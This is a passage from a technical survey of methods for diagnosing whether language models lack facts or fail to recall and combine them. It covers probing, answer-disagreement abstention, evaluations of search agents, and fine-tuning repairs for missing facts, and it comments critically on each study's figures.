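On the measure that allows many tries, meaningless filler never did as well as real thinking, so what the model writes matters too. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named Jitari Malla, who was not one of the ten. With the first nine kings listed in the prompt, it correctly named Birendra. With filler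 of the same length, it named the seventh king.

The storage test probably works much the same way, since it also surrounds the missing fact with related ones. The same effect complicates the check for a located gap, because adding a fact to the prompt may correct the whole answer by triggering recall of a different fact that the model had stored but failed to retrieve.

Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash stated while thinking. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the stated facts were true and 26% of the time when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false stated facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when they compared answers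 to the same question. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that a model allowed to think failed to recall some facts it knew without thinking. A failed probe is therefore worth running both with and without thinking.

Models trained to reason don't make the best use of reasoning when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four such models on trivia and web-search questions and found that they recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step. The same instruction makes no difference to them in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved their recall further, so a model that fails a question today may answer it correctly after training that was never meant to add the fact.

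### Knowledge that is visible only inside the model

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's activations contain facts that its answers do not. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $S(q,a)$ be a score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. The model's knowledge by that score is the share of pairs in the right order:

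$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big].$$

They compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's output, such as how likely the model is to write an answer or to call that answer true when asked. The internal score comes from a probing classifier, a small program they trained to recognize right answers from the model's activations. They call it *hidden knowledge* when the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

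The internal score was better for all three models, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a 76% probability and "Volvo" 1%. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's probability of writing each answer put the right one higher in three of the pairs, and the classifier's score did so in all eight.

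For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers sampled from the model was right. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list by hand for these questions, and the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. Repeated probes would not have revealed these facts in any practical number of tries.

This evidence deserves some caution. Picking the right answer from a list requires only recognition, so the same clues can help as in multiple choice. For example, "Volvo Buses" repeats a word from the question. That clue could also raise the external scores, so it can't easily explain the whole gap. But the information may be present without the model being able to use it, as Belinkov warned about probing classifiers in general.

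Hidden knowledge may also be easier to reach than it looks. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt would bring out some of these facts. Later experiments support this, because models that were allowed to think gave correct answers that they almost never gave without thinking. All three models in the 2025 study answered without thinking. It is unknown whether larger models have as much hidden knowledge, because the method requires a thousand answers per question and access to the model's activations.

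### When missing facts are the likelier explanation

A model is relatively likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, because developers usually include it in their training text and many other sites repeat its content. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other material. A model is far less likely to have stored a drug trial's secondary results, a local court's ruling or a company's internal rules.

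How much this changes the reading of a failed probe depends on two quantities. Let $e$ be the share of facts in a field that a model encodes and $r$ the share of encoded facts that it recalls. If it always fails on the facts it has not encoded, the share of failures that are missing facts is

$$\frac{1 - e}{1 - er}.$$

GPT-5's results on Wikipedia give $e = 0.953$ and $r = 0.646$. Keeping $r$ the same and lowering $e$ gives the following:

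| Facts encoded | Failures that are missing facts |
|---|---|
| 95.3% | 12% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 20% | 92% |

If a model encodes less than about 74% of the facts in a field, most of its failures are due to missing facts. Recall is probably also worse in specialist fields, which slightly lowers the share of failures due to missing facts. If $r = 0.5$ and a model encodes half the facts, 67% of its failures would be due to missing facts.

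For events after a model's training data ends, $e$ is close to zero, so a failed probe indicates that the fact is absent. Many of the facts in the TRACK benchmark are about such events. But Bulgakov's birth year appears in encyclopedias, so a strong model that gets it wrong has very probably still stored it.

### Following up a failed probe

By definition, a located gap can exist even when the fact is in the model's weights, so these findings don't invalidate the diagnosis. They do affect what to do about the gap, and a tester can add two tests to help determine whether the fact is in the weights.

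The easier check is to repeat the probe with thinking on, or with thinking off if it was on before. If the model now reliably gives 1891, it had most likely stored the year, unless its thinking shows that it worked out the year from other dates.

If the model still fails, the tester can imitate the storage test with a passage about Bulgakov's life that ends right before his birth year would appear. The tester should remove details that would let a model calculate or estimate the year, such as his age at death or the fact that he finished his medical degree in 1916, and then run the same passage with an invented name in place of Bulgakov's. The model has stored the fact if it gives 1891 for Bulgakov but not for the invented man. If it gives 1891 for both, it is inferring the year from clues in the passage.

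A model that fails all of these tests has probably not stored the year, but this is not certain, because some facts could be found only by a classifier. Refusals and deliberately withheld answers can also look like gaps. The tester should therefore record "not recalled, even with thinking and a passage", along with the model and settings.

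## Comparing direct and step-by-step answers to detect errors

To grade probes, a tester needs the correct answer to every sub-question, and often nobody has written these answers down. The tester can still detect some errors by asking the model the whole question, then having it work through the sub-questions, and checking whether the two final answers match. Madhwal and colleagues tested how well this works in a study published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026.

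They put 1,433 questions from six datasets to nine models closed-book, asking each question in three ways:

- **Direct:** the model answers the whole question.
- **One call:** the prompt lists all the sub-questions, and the model answers them in order in a single reply.
- **Separate calls:** a program sends one sub-question at a time, filling in the model's own earlier answers. The model sees the original question only in a final call that turns the chain into an answer.

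People had checked every decomposition, so few disagreements should come from a bad plan.

### What decomposition does to accuracy

The table averages the published results over the six datasets, giving each dataset equal weight.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with one call | Change with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22% | +10 points | +5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | +10 | +7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | +11 | +14 |
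| Qwen3 32B | 24% | +12 | +9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | +12 | +11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | +11 | +12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | −3 | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | +1 | −3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 0 | −4 |

The largest gain was 29 points, for Qwen2.5 72B on Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, no model gained more than 5 points.

Decomposition can repair a composition failure, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. If a model has stored Pasternak as the author of *The Master and Margarita*, it will answer the first sub-question with "Pasternak" and the second with his birth year, 1890. The gain is therefore limited to questions for which the model can recall every fact. The sub-questions may also help it recall a fact it has stored. When asked directly when the first location of the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened, GPT-5.1 answered 31 March 1971, but it gave the correct date, 30 March, after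 naming Starbucks. A one-day difference in a single case could be chance.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain nothing because they have already learned to break questions down internally. But GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning effort set to medium, so it could think before giving its "direct" answer. Llama 3.3 and Mistral 7B have no such mode, and the prompt limited them to the final answer. The study therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of thinking. The small losses with separate calls may come from missing context, since a sub-question can be ambiguous without the original question.

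### Answering "I don't know" when the answers differ

Madhwal and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule called disagreement-based abstention. If the direct and decomposed answers differ in meaning, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the direct answer. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether the two answers match.

They compared this rule with two methods that need less compute. In one, they asked the model whether it was sure of its answer. In the other, they let it answer "I don't know" and showed it 15 example questions, including four it had previously got wrong.

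F1 and AUROC measure how well each method detects wrong direct answers. F1 combines precision (the share of refusals where the direct answer was wrong) with recall (the share of wrong direct answers that the method refuses). For a yes-or-no rule like this one, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers refused and the share of right answers kept. Refusing at random scores 0.5. The table again averages scores over the six datasets, and its last row shows the scores for refusing every question.

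| Method (F1 / AUROC) | GPT-5.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| "I don't know" allowed, with examples | 0.41 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| Disagreement, one call | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.75 |
| Disagreement, separate calls | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.73 |
| Refuse if unsure or if one-call answer differs | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.71 |
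| Always refuse | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.50 |

For all three models, disagreement does better on average than either of the methods that use less compute. Qwen3 8B gets 83% of the questions wrong, so a system that refused every question would have an F1 of 0.91, slightly above the 0.90 that disagreement achieves. The AUROC of 0.75 is better evidence that disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

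Asking "Are you sure?" worked clearly better than comparing direct and step-by-step answers in one case, GPT-5.1 on CRAG, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.53. The published rates imply that GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer both times for about 35 of its 57 errors there, so comparing the answers could not detect them. Refusing to answer when either method flagged a possible error raised the F1 to 0.75.

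The rule uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer with one call and 5.9 times as many with separate calls, while asking "are you sure?" uses 1.3 times as many. Most of the rule's extra tokens are in the prompts, which usually cost less than generated text. The one-call version generates only about 2.5 times as much text as a direct answer.

Refusing is also not always the best response to a disagreement. On Bamboogle, Llama 3.3 70B's direct answer and one-call decomposed answer differed for 64 of 123 questions. The direct answer was right in only about 5 of these cases and the one-call answer in about 38, so a user would often be better off with the one-call answer than with none. This doesn't work for GPT-5.1, because when only one of its two answers was right, it was slightly more often the direct answer.

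### Comparison with repeated sampling

A more familiar way to detect uncertainty is to ask the same question several times, which is usually called self-consistency. Madhwal and colleagues collected seven direct answers per question and had the system decline to answer when no answer appeared at least four times. This caught few errors. On MuSiQue, it detected 5% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, while disagreement between the direct answer and the one-call answer detected 59%.

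Much of that difference comes from the lenient threshold. A model passes if it gives the same wrong answer four times out of seven, although it is clearly unsure. In a second test on three datasets, the researchers counted how many of the seven answers matched and chose the best threshold for each model, which was always six or seven.

| Model | Repeated sampling (F1 / AUROC) | Disagreement, one call |
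|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.73 |

Repeated sampling was slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the three strongest models that was included in this test. It uses about 6.5 times as many tokens as a direct answer, so the two methods use roughly the same number of tokens.

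### What the Reliability Multiplier measures

Madhwal and colleagues summarize the value of agreement with a number they call the Reliability Multiplier:

$$RM = \frac{\text{direct answer right, and the two answers agree}}{\text{direct answer right, but the two answers differ}}$$

It reached 50.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka. A reader could easily take this to mean that agreeing answers are extremely reliable, but the formula leaves out every wrong answer. These two invented models each answer 100 questions:

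| | Agree, right | Agree, wrong | Differ, right | Differ, wrong | Multiplier | Agreeing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 91% |
| Model B | 50 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 59% |

The multiplier is the same for both, although Model B is wrong far more often when its answers agree. To find the chance that an agreeing answer is right, a reader also needs the direct accuracy $a$ and the share of questions $c$ on which the answers agree:

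$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{a}{c} \cdot \frac{RM}{RM + 1}.$$

The study reports all three numbers. For the one-call version they give these results:

| Model and dataset | Multiplier | Right overall | Right when the answers agree | Right when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mintaka | 50.2 | 86% | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 12.4 | 65% | 74% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 10.2 | 46% | 86% | 8% |
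| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bamboogle | 5.4 | 84% | 91% | 59% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest multiplier, and its answers are the most reliable when the direct and decomposed answers agree. For this model, the rule would also withhold more right answers than wrong ones, because when the two answers differed, the direct one was right 59% of the time.

A model whose direct and step-by-step answers usually agree gets a high multiplier even if agreement is unrelated to correctness. In that case the multiplier would be $c/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the fraction of questions on which the two answers agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers agreed on 93.3% of the Mintaka questions, which would give a multiplier of 13.9, so only the excess over 13.9 is evidence that agreement helps predict correctness.

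The same calculation makes small models look better. Mistral 7B has a multiplier of only 0.8 on CRAG, but the multiplier would be 0.33 if agreement were uninformative. Its direct and step-by-step answers agree on just 24.7% of the questions. These agreeing answers are right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for all its direct answers.

### What disagreement can and cannot diagnose

For the Bulgakov question, the rule could meet any of these cases:

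| Direct answer | Decomposed answer | The rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1891 | Bulgakov, then 1891 | answers | Both facts recalled |
| 1890 | Bulgakov, then 1891 | refuses | Composition failure, with no fact missing |
| 1891 | Pasternak, then 1890 | refuses | Shortcut or lucky guess |
| 1890 | Pasternak, then 1890 | answers | The wrong author, unnoticed |

The last row shows the kind of gap that atomic probes are meant to find. Comparing final answers doesn't reveal it, because the model makes the same mistake both times. When the answers differ, the comparison shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify a missing fact. The advantage of comparing answers is that it works on questions whose answers nobody has looked up.

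Madhwal and colleagues report that both answers were wrong in 67% of the frontier-model disagreements they categorized, which they interpret as knowledge gaps. This figure is probably too high, because the cases seem to include questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. On CRAG, the percentages for GPT-5.1 correspond to 62 cases, including 49 in which both answers were wrong, but its answers differed on only about 30 questions. The published agreement rates suggest that when GPT-5.1's answers did differ, both were wrong roughly half the time.

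Two wrong answers, one direct and one step-by-step, don't prove that the model is missing a fact either, because the question or its reference answer may be faulty. One of the paper's examples is the ambiguous question about Punjab's largest city. Another asks for the father of Anwer Ali's father. The paper reaches its reference answer, Ahmad Shah Bahadur, by treating Muhammad Shah as his son, but Muhammad Shah was Ahmad Shah's father.

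The method also depends on good decompositions, since a vague sub-question can cause a false alarm. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, give the example of asking which mythology the birthplace of Eutychides belongs to. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked directly. When answering in steps, it correctly named the birthplace as Sicyon, but the next sub-question was only what Sicyon is part of, and it answered "Corinthia", the surrounding region.

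### Newer versions of the comparison

Bottman and colleagues make almost the same comparison as Madhwal and colleagues, but they score how closely the two answers match instead of recording a yes or no. They tested 12 models without thinking on two-step questions from four datasets, two of them closed-book. Across the models, the rate of agreement correlated closely with accuracy. A line fitted to 11 models predicted the accuracy of the twelfth to within 3.0 percentage points on average, without any reference answers for that model. The same procedure with ten reasoning samples per question was off by 4.6 points.

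For individual questions, they found that adding agreement to three-sample self-consistency raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16. They call this an equal-cost comparison, but the combined method needs six model calls, while self-consistency alone needs three. In a fairer comparison, agreement alone, with three calls, predicted correctness better than ten-sample self-consistency on all four datasets. On two of those datasets, however, the spread of the ten sampled answers predicted correctness better than agreement did.

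They also tested five thinking models, taking the sub-questions from each model's own reasoning. One model answered "Clark Gable" when asked directly whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married, but when it answered step by step, it identified Vivien Leigh and named her two husbands. For these models, sampling three answers to the same question predicted correctness better than agreement between the direct and step-by-step answers did, and using both predicted it best. This fits the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro and suggests that testers should combine the comparison with repeated sampling for thinking models.

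Neither method catches an error that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 answers per question and counted the errors where all 15 matched the model's greedy answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Methods based on sampling did no better than chance at detecting the consistent errors, which is nearly true by definition because the sampled answers all agree. Asking the model to judge its own answer was also less reliable on these errors.

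A second model can help detect errors, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently answered wrongly. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that when a model's answers barely vary, other models disagree with it more if it is wrong. The paper tested longer answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

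*BEACON* (2026) combines several signals, including stability under paraphrasing and consistency of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.81, about 0.23 higher than the score from measuring the spread of sampled answers alone. On yes-or-no questions its AUROC was only 0.54, perhaps because two unrelated guesses often match when only two answers are possible.

### Finding the doubtful step

Other methods try to identify which step is uncertain. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) compares many reasoning attempts and flags steps that the others don't support. Liu and colleagues sample ten answers to each sub-question, repeating this for every earlier answer the model gave. For the Bulgakov question, the confidence in a year would be

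$$P(\text{year}) = \sum_{\text{author}} P(\text{author}) \, P(\text{year} \mid \text{author}).$$

Suppose the model names Bulgakov as the author six times out of ten and Pasternak four times. It gives 1891 as Bulgakov's birth year nine times out of ten, and always gives 1890 for Pasternak. Its confidence in 1891 is then $0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$. The author is the less certain step, so the tester can look that up first.

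Liu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B on MuSiQue, giving the model the relevant passages and correct decompositions. When the final answer was wrong, the least certain step was the first wrong one 70% of the time. Over half of these questions have only two steps, so picking a step at random would also find the first error fairly often. The results may differ when the model has to answer without the passages. Also, a model that always names Pasternak would appear certain of the author whether or not that answer is right.

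How often a model repeats an answer also differs from the probability that it is right. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence in two-hop questions with its confidence in the second hop when it was told the correct bridge entity. They argue that the second hop is easier, so confidence in it should be at least as high, but in 31% of cases it was lower.

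They regard this as incoherent, but some of these cases have a simpler explanation. A model could answer 1890 every time because it always identifies the author as Pasternak, yet give sometimes 1891 and sometimes 1892 when asked about Bulgakov. It would then appear more confident on the whole question than on the second hop only because the two answers were about different authors.

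## Using located gaps to evaluate search agents and to train models

In the tests so far, the model had no search tools. Many people now use models as search agents, which look up facts on the web before they answer. An agent can get each fact from a web page or from its own weights, and it can fail to use a fact from either source. Atomic probes help separate these cases. They can also show a developer which facts to train a model on, although the model may still be unable to use a fact it has learned this way.

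### Separating missing facts from unused ones

*Demystifying Deep Search*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, tests search agents on the 200 questions of its WebDetective benchmark. In one question, the agent must name the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. The agent searches a modified copy of Wikipedia that hides the direct answer, so it has to go through other relatives. Kane's brother is Chad Cornes, Chad's stepmother is Nicole Cornes, and Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes. Each name stays hidden until the agent opens the previous person's page, so a log of opened pages shows which facts the agent could have found.

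For each fact whose page the agent never opened, the researchers probe the model closed-book with a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". They set $k_i = 1$ if the agent opened the page that contains fact $i$ or the model fills the blank correctly, and $k_i = 0$ otherwise. For a chain of $n$ facts, the agent has sufficient knowledge when

$$KS = \prod_{i=1}^{n} k_i = 1,$$

which means that no fact in the chain is missing.

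The researchers tested 25 models from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, had sufficient knowledge for only 16% and answered 24% correctly. The published scores fit the following counts:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient knowledge, right answer | 88 | 11 |
| Sufficient knowledge, wrong answer | 69 | 17 |
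| Sufficient knowledge, no answer | 1 | 4 |
| Fact missing, right answer | 13 | 37 |
| Fact missing, wrong answer | 27 | 108 |
| Fact missing, no answer | 2 | 23 |

GPT-5 failed 99 questions but had every fact it needed for 70 of them, so by this measure missing facts explain at most 29 of its failures. The true number may be higher, because the measure counts a fact as found once the agent opens the page that states it, even if the agent overlooks the fact there.

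*Demystifying Deep Search* uses another test to examine why agents fail when they have all the facts. The model gets the question again without its search history. It is given only the facts in the chain whose pages it opened, and must supply the rest from memory. The paper labels a wrong answer here "forget". It labels a correct answer "lead-astray" if the model answered wrongly after its search, because the clutter in the search history seems to have misled the model.

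GPT-5's rates correspond to 28 forget cases and 52 lead-astray cases, so it was misled by its own search more often than it failed to answer from a clean list of facts. For the average model, the forget rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the lead-astray rate.

"Forget" is a misleading name for some of these cases. If the agent opened every page in the chain, it didn't need to recall any of the facts, so a wrong answer is a composition failure. The 28 forget cases also include ten questions that GPT-5 answered correctly when it searched, because the published rate counts correct answers too, as it did for Grok-4.

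### Right answers without the required facts

Of GPT-OSS-120B's 48 right answers, 37 were to questions for which it supposedly lacked a fact. One explanation is that it knew the answers directly. A model can know that Graham Cornes is Kane's father without knowing anything about Chad's stepmother, and the probes cover only the facts in the chain. The researchers removed questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B could answer closed-book, but another model may know answers that Qwen3-235B did not.

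The agent may also have found another route to the answer. The main text describes a judge that checks whether the opened pages support the answer in some other way, but the formal definition in the appendix omits this check. A separate search score credits a right answer despite a missing fact if the agent searched and took no more steps than the reference route. Only 15 of the 37 answers earned this credit.

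The probes may have failed for GPT-OSS-120B. Its forget rate is 100%, meaning it failed the clean test on all 32 questions for which it had sufficient knowledge, yet it had answered 11 of them correctly while searching. A technical fault, such as software that could not read the model's replies outside the search setting, would explain this better than forgetting. If the same fault affected the probes, every fact would count as missing unless the agent had opened the page containing it. That would also explain why the model's 16% is so far below the next lowest figure, 48.5% for o3-mini.

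A tester can detect such faults by also probing the model on facts it stated correctly during its search. If the model fails on those too, the probes are faulty.

### Checking what an agent knew before it searched

A search agent can give a right answer that it would have given without searching. Asked when the author of *The Master and Margarita* was born, an agent might look up the novel, open a few pages and answer 1891, but it might have given the same year with no search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measures how often models can answer questions without searching on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions that are meant to require long web searches. A model was counted as able to answer a question if it was right in at least one of four tries.

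| Model | Right without tools | Right with tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 points |

The two models score about the same with tools, but MiniMax could answer 44.5% of the questions without searching. A tester who saw only the scores with tools would credit its search with answers it may have already known.

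The gain from tools is only a rough measure of search ability. It can be too low because an agent may be able to find answers it already knows. It can also be too high if the closed-book test misses some of the model's knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran without thinking in the closed-book test, so it may have failed to recall facts it had stored. The closed-book test should use the same thinking setting as the search.

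In another experiment, agents searched a fixed library from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools but only 6.2% with this library. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm what they already believe and do badly when they find no confirmation.

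The instructions may have contributed to this drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that could recall the right answer but found no evidence for it therefore had some reason to withhold it. The library also still contained documents that looked relevant but did not help.

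### Questions about recent, obscure facts

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each with at least one clue from the previous 90 days. They took the clues from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software flaws, and left out widely reported events. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly.

With tools, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models dropped by 14 to 36 points, somewhat less than the 25 to 40 points given in the abstract. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score (51.4%) and GLM 5.1 had the highest of the open models (68.0%), but DeepSeek v3.2 scored higher than GLM 5.1 on the new questions (37.6% to 33.9%). The rankings still agreed fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.74.

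People who searched the web solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. This suggests that the new questions are not much harder in themselves, and that the models lost points because they could no longer rely on memory. But the models could also have faced difficulties specific to agents. For example, all the agents used one search service, which may cover obscure recent pages poorly.

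The closed-book result will also go out of date. A model trained on text written after the questions may have learned some of the facts, so testers need to repeat the check for each new model.

A model with a closed-book score near zero may still know some of the facts in a question. One question in *LiveBrowseComp* describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and an older flaw of the same type in an email marketing tool, then asks for the year of the older one, which is 2020. A model may already know about the older flaw and need to search only for the newer one. Probing each fact separately, as in WebDetective, would show which facts the model had to find by searching.

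An agent could use the same information to decide when to search. *MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could choose between memory and retrieval for each sub-question. Its questions depend on one to four facts from Wikidata, which vary in popularity in one set and in how new they are in another. GPT-4o chose to answer from memory for 93.5% of the sub-questions in the popularity set, and its choices matched the reference only 37.1% of the time.

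The results for the popularity set exaggerate the problem, because the reference choice seems to depend on how often a fact appears in Wikipedia rather than whether the model knows it. A model that recalled a rare fact would still be marked wrong for relying on memory. The set with new facts is better evidence of overconfidence. GPT-4o chose memory for 69.2% of the sub-questions in that set, although it could answer only 21.2% of the set's single-fact questions closed-book.

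### Training a model on the facts it misses

If a model must work without search, a developer can try to put the missing facts into its weights. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, tried this with Qwen3-14B and two collections of about 6,000 medical facts each, one on diabetes and the other on gastroparesis, a condition in which the stomach empties too slowly.

They trained the model on a multiple-choice question about each fact, then tested it on a second question about the same fact. They did this for both diseases and with two kinds of training question, one written from the fact alone and one written with related facts from the same passage. The four resulting models answered 96.0% to 97.7% of the test questions correctly.

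An LLM judge then examined the 732 wrong answers from all four models:

| Judge's explanation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | 417 (57%) |
| The test question is faulty | 219 (30%) |
| The fact itself is wrong or unsupported | 96 (13%) |

Training on every failed question would therefore have taught the models some false facts. Fonseka and Jha discarded the invalid facts, rewrote the faulty questions and generated several new training questions for each fact a model lacked. After each round of training, they retested all the remaining facts, because learning one fact can make a model forget another. They generated more training questions for the facts that a model kept getting wrong.

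After nine or ten rounds, every model answered all the remaining test questions correctly, but the researchers had removed facts that a model kept getting wrong. A second judge classed 129 of these, across the four models, as valid facts that the model could not learn. Counting them as failures would put the scores between 99.2% and 99.7%. The researchers also used the same test questions in every round to decide what to train on, so the final score is little evidence of how the models would do on new wordings.

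The reinforcement learning used questions with one or two facts. The more useful test is whether the repaired models do better on longer questions. The table gives the results for gastroparesis questions written with related facts.

| Training | 3 facts | 4 facts | 5 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Single facts | 96.6% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Single facts, then reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 93.9% | 90.6% |
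| Single facts, then repair | 96.8% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Single facts, repair, then reinforcement learning | 98.7% | 96.2% | 93.4% |

Repair added little by itself, but the average gain from reinforcement learning was 2.4 points with repair, compared with 0.3 points without it. The pattern was similar for diabetes.

Fonseka and Jha shuffled the four options to control for models guessing from the position of the right one, which changed each model's average accuracy by less than one point. They also used the same reinforcement learning settings for repaired and unrepaired models. But their main comparison doesn't include a model that received the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen facts, so the later gain may come partly from the extra training rather than from choosing the missing facts.

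In this version of the experiment, the first judge found 140 missing facts. If all facts were equally common in the longer questions, about 11% of the five-fact questions would include at least one of them. Yet repair alone raised accuracy on the five-fact questions by only 0.4 points. Perhaps the model was already getting many of the affected questions right from clues in the options or the patient description. It may also have learned to answer questions about the new facts without learning to build on them.

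### Facts a model can state but not use

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, by Zhiyun Shi, examines that second possibility. In the experiments, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters received new facts that contradicted what they had learned, for example that the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. Invented changes like this make it clear whether a model is relying on the new fact or the old one.

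After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. They also recalled 86% to 91% of the second facts needed for the two-hop questions, such as Latvia's official language. Combining these facts perfectly would have let them answer over 80% of the two-hop questions correctly, but they answered 30% without thinking first. For example, when asked for the official language of the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship, one model gave the country, Latvia, instead of its language.

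Balesni, Korbak and Evans named this failure the two-hop curse in 2024. It mainly affects questions in which the new fact comes first and its answer is the bridge entity. When the new fact comes last, its answer is also the final answer, and models given ordinary fine-tuning answered correctly 81% to 89% of the time. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about the birth-year question after teaching a model that Bulgakov wrote *The Master and Margarita* than after teaching it that Bulgakov was born in 1891.

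According to Shi, the problem arises because fine-tuning trains the model to produce the right word at the end of its computation, but the second hop uses the bridge entity in the middle layers. After fine-tuning, the middle-layer activations at the end of the description of the country often still resembled those for Russia. In Qwen2.5-7B, near the layer where the second hop stops using these activations, they were closer to those for the new entity than to those for the old one on fewer than 40% of the questions.

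An experiment on the activations supports this explanation. For each question, Shi recorded the original model's activations as it read a sentence such as "This is about Latvia", then copied them into the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B at the point of the description. This raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method. The model could therefore perform the second hop once it had a usable representation of the country.

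The proposed remedy, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary objective of predicting the next piece of text, and $w$ sets the weight of the added terms. The first of these is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}.$$

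Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the model's activation at layer $t$ after it processes a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation at that layer when it processes "Latvia". Training reduces the distance between the two. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ keeps the corresponding activations for a few other people from changing, so that the model does not start to identify those people as Latvian too.

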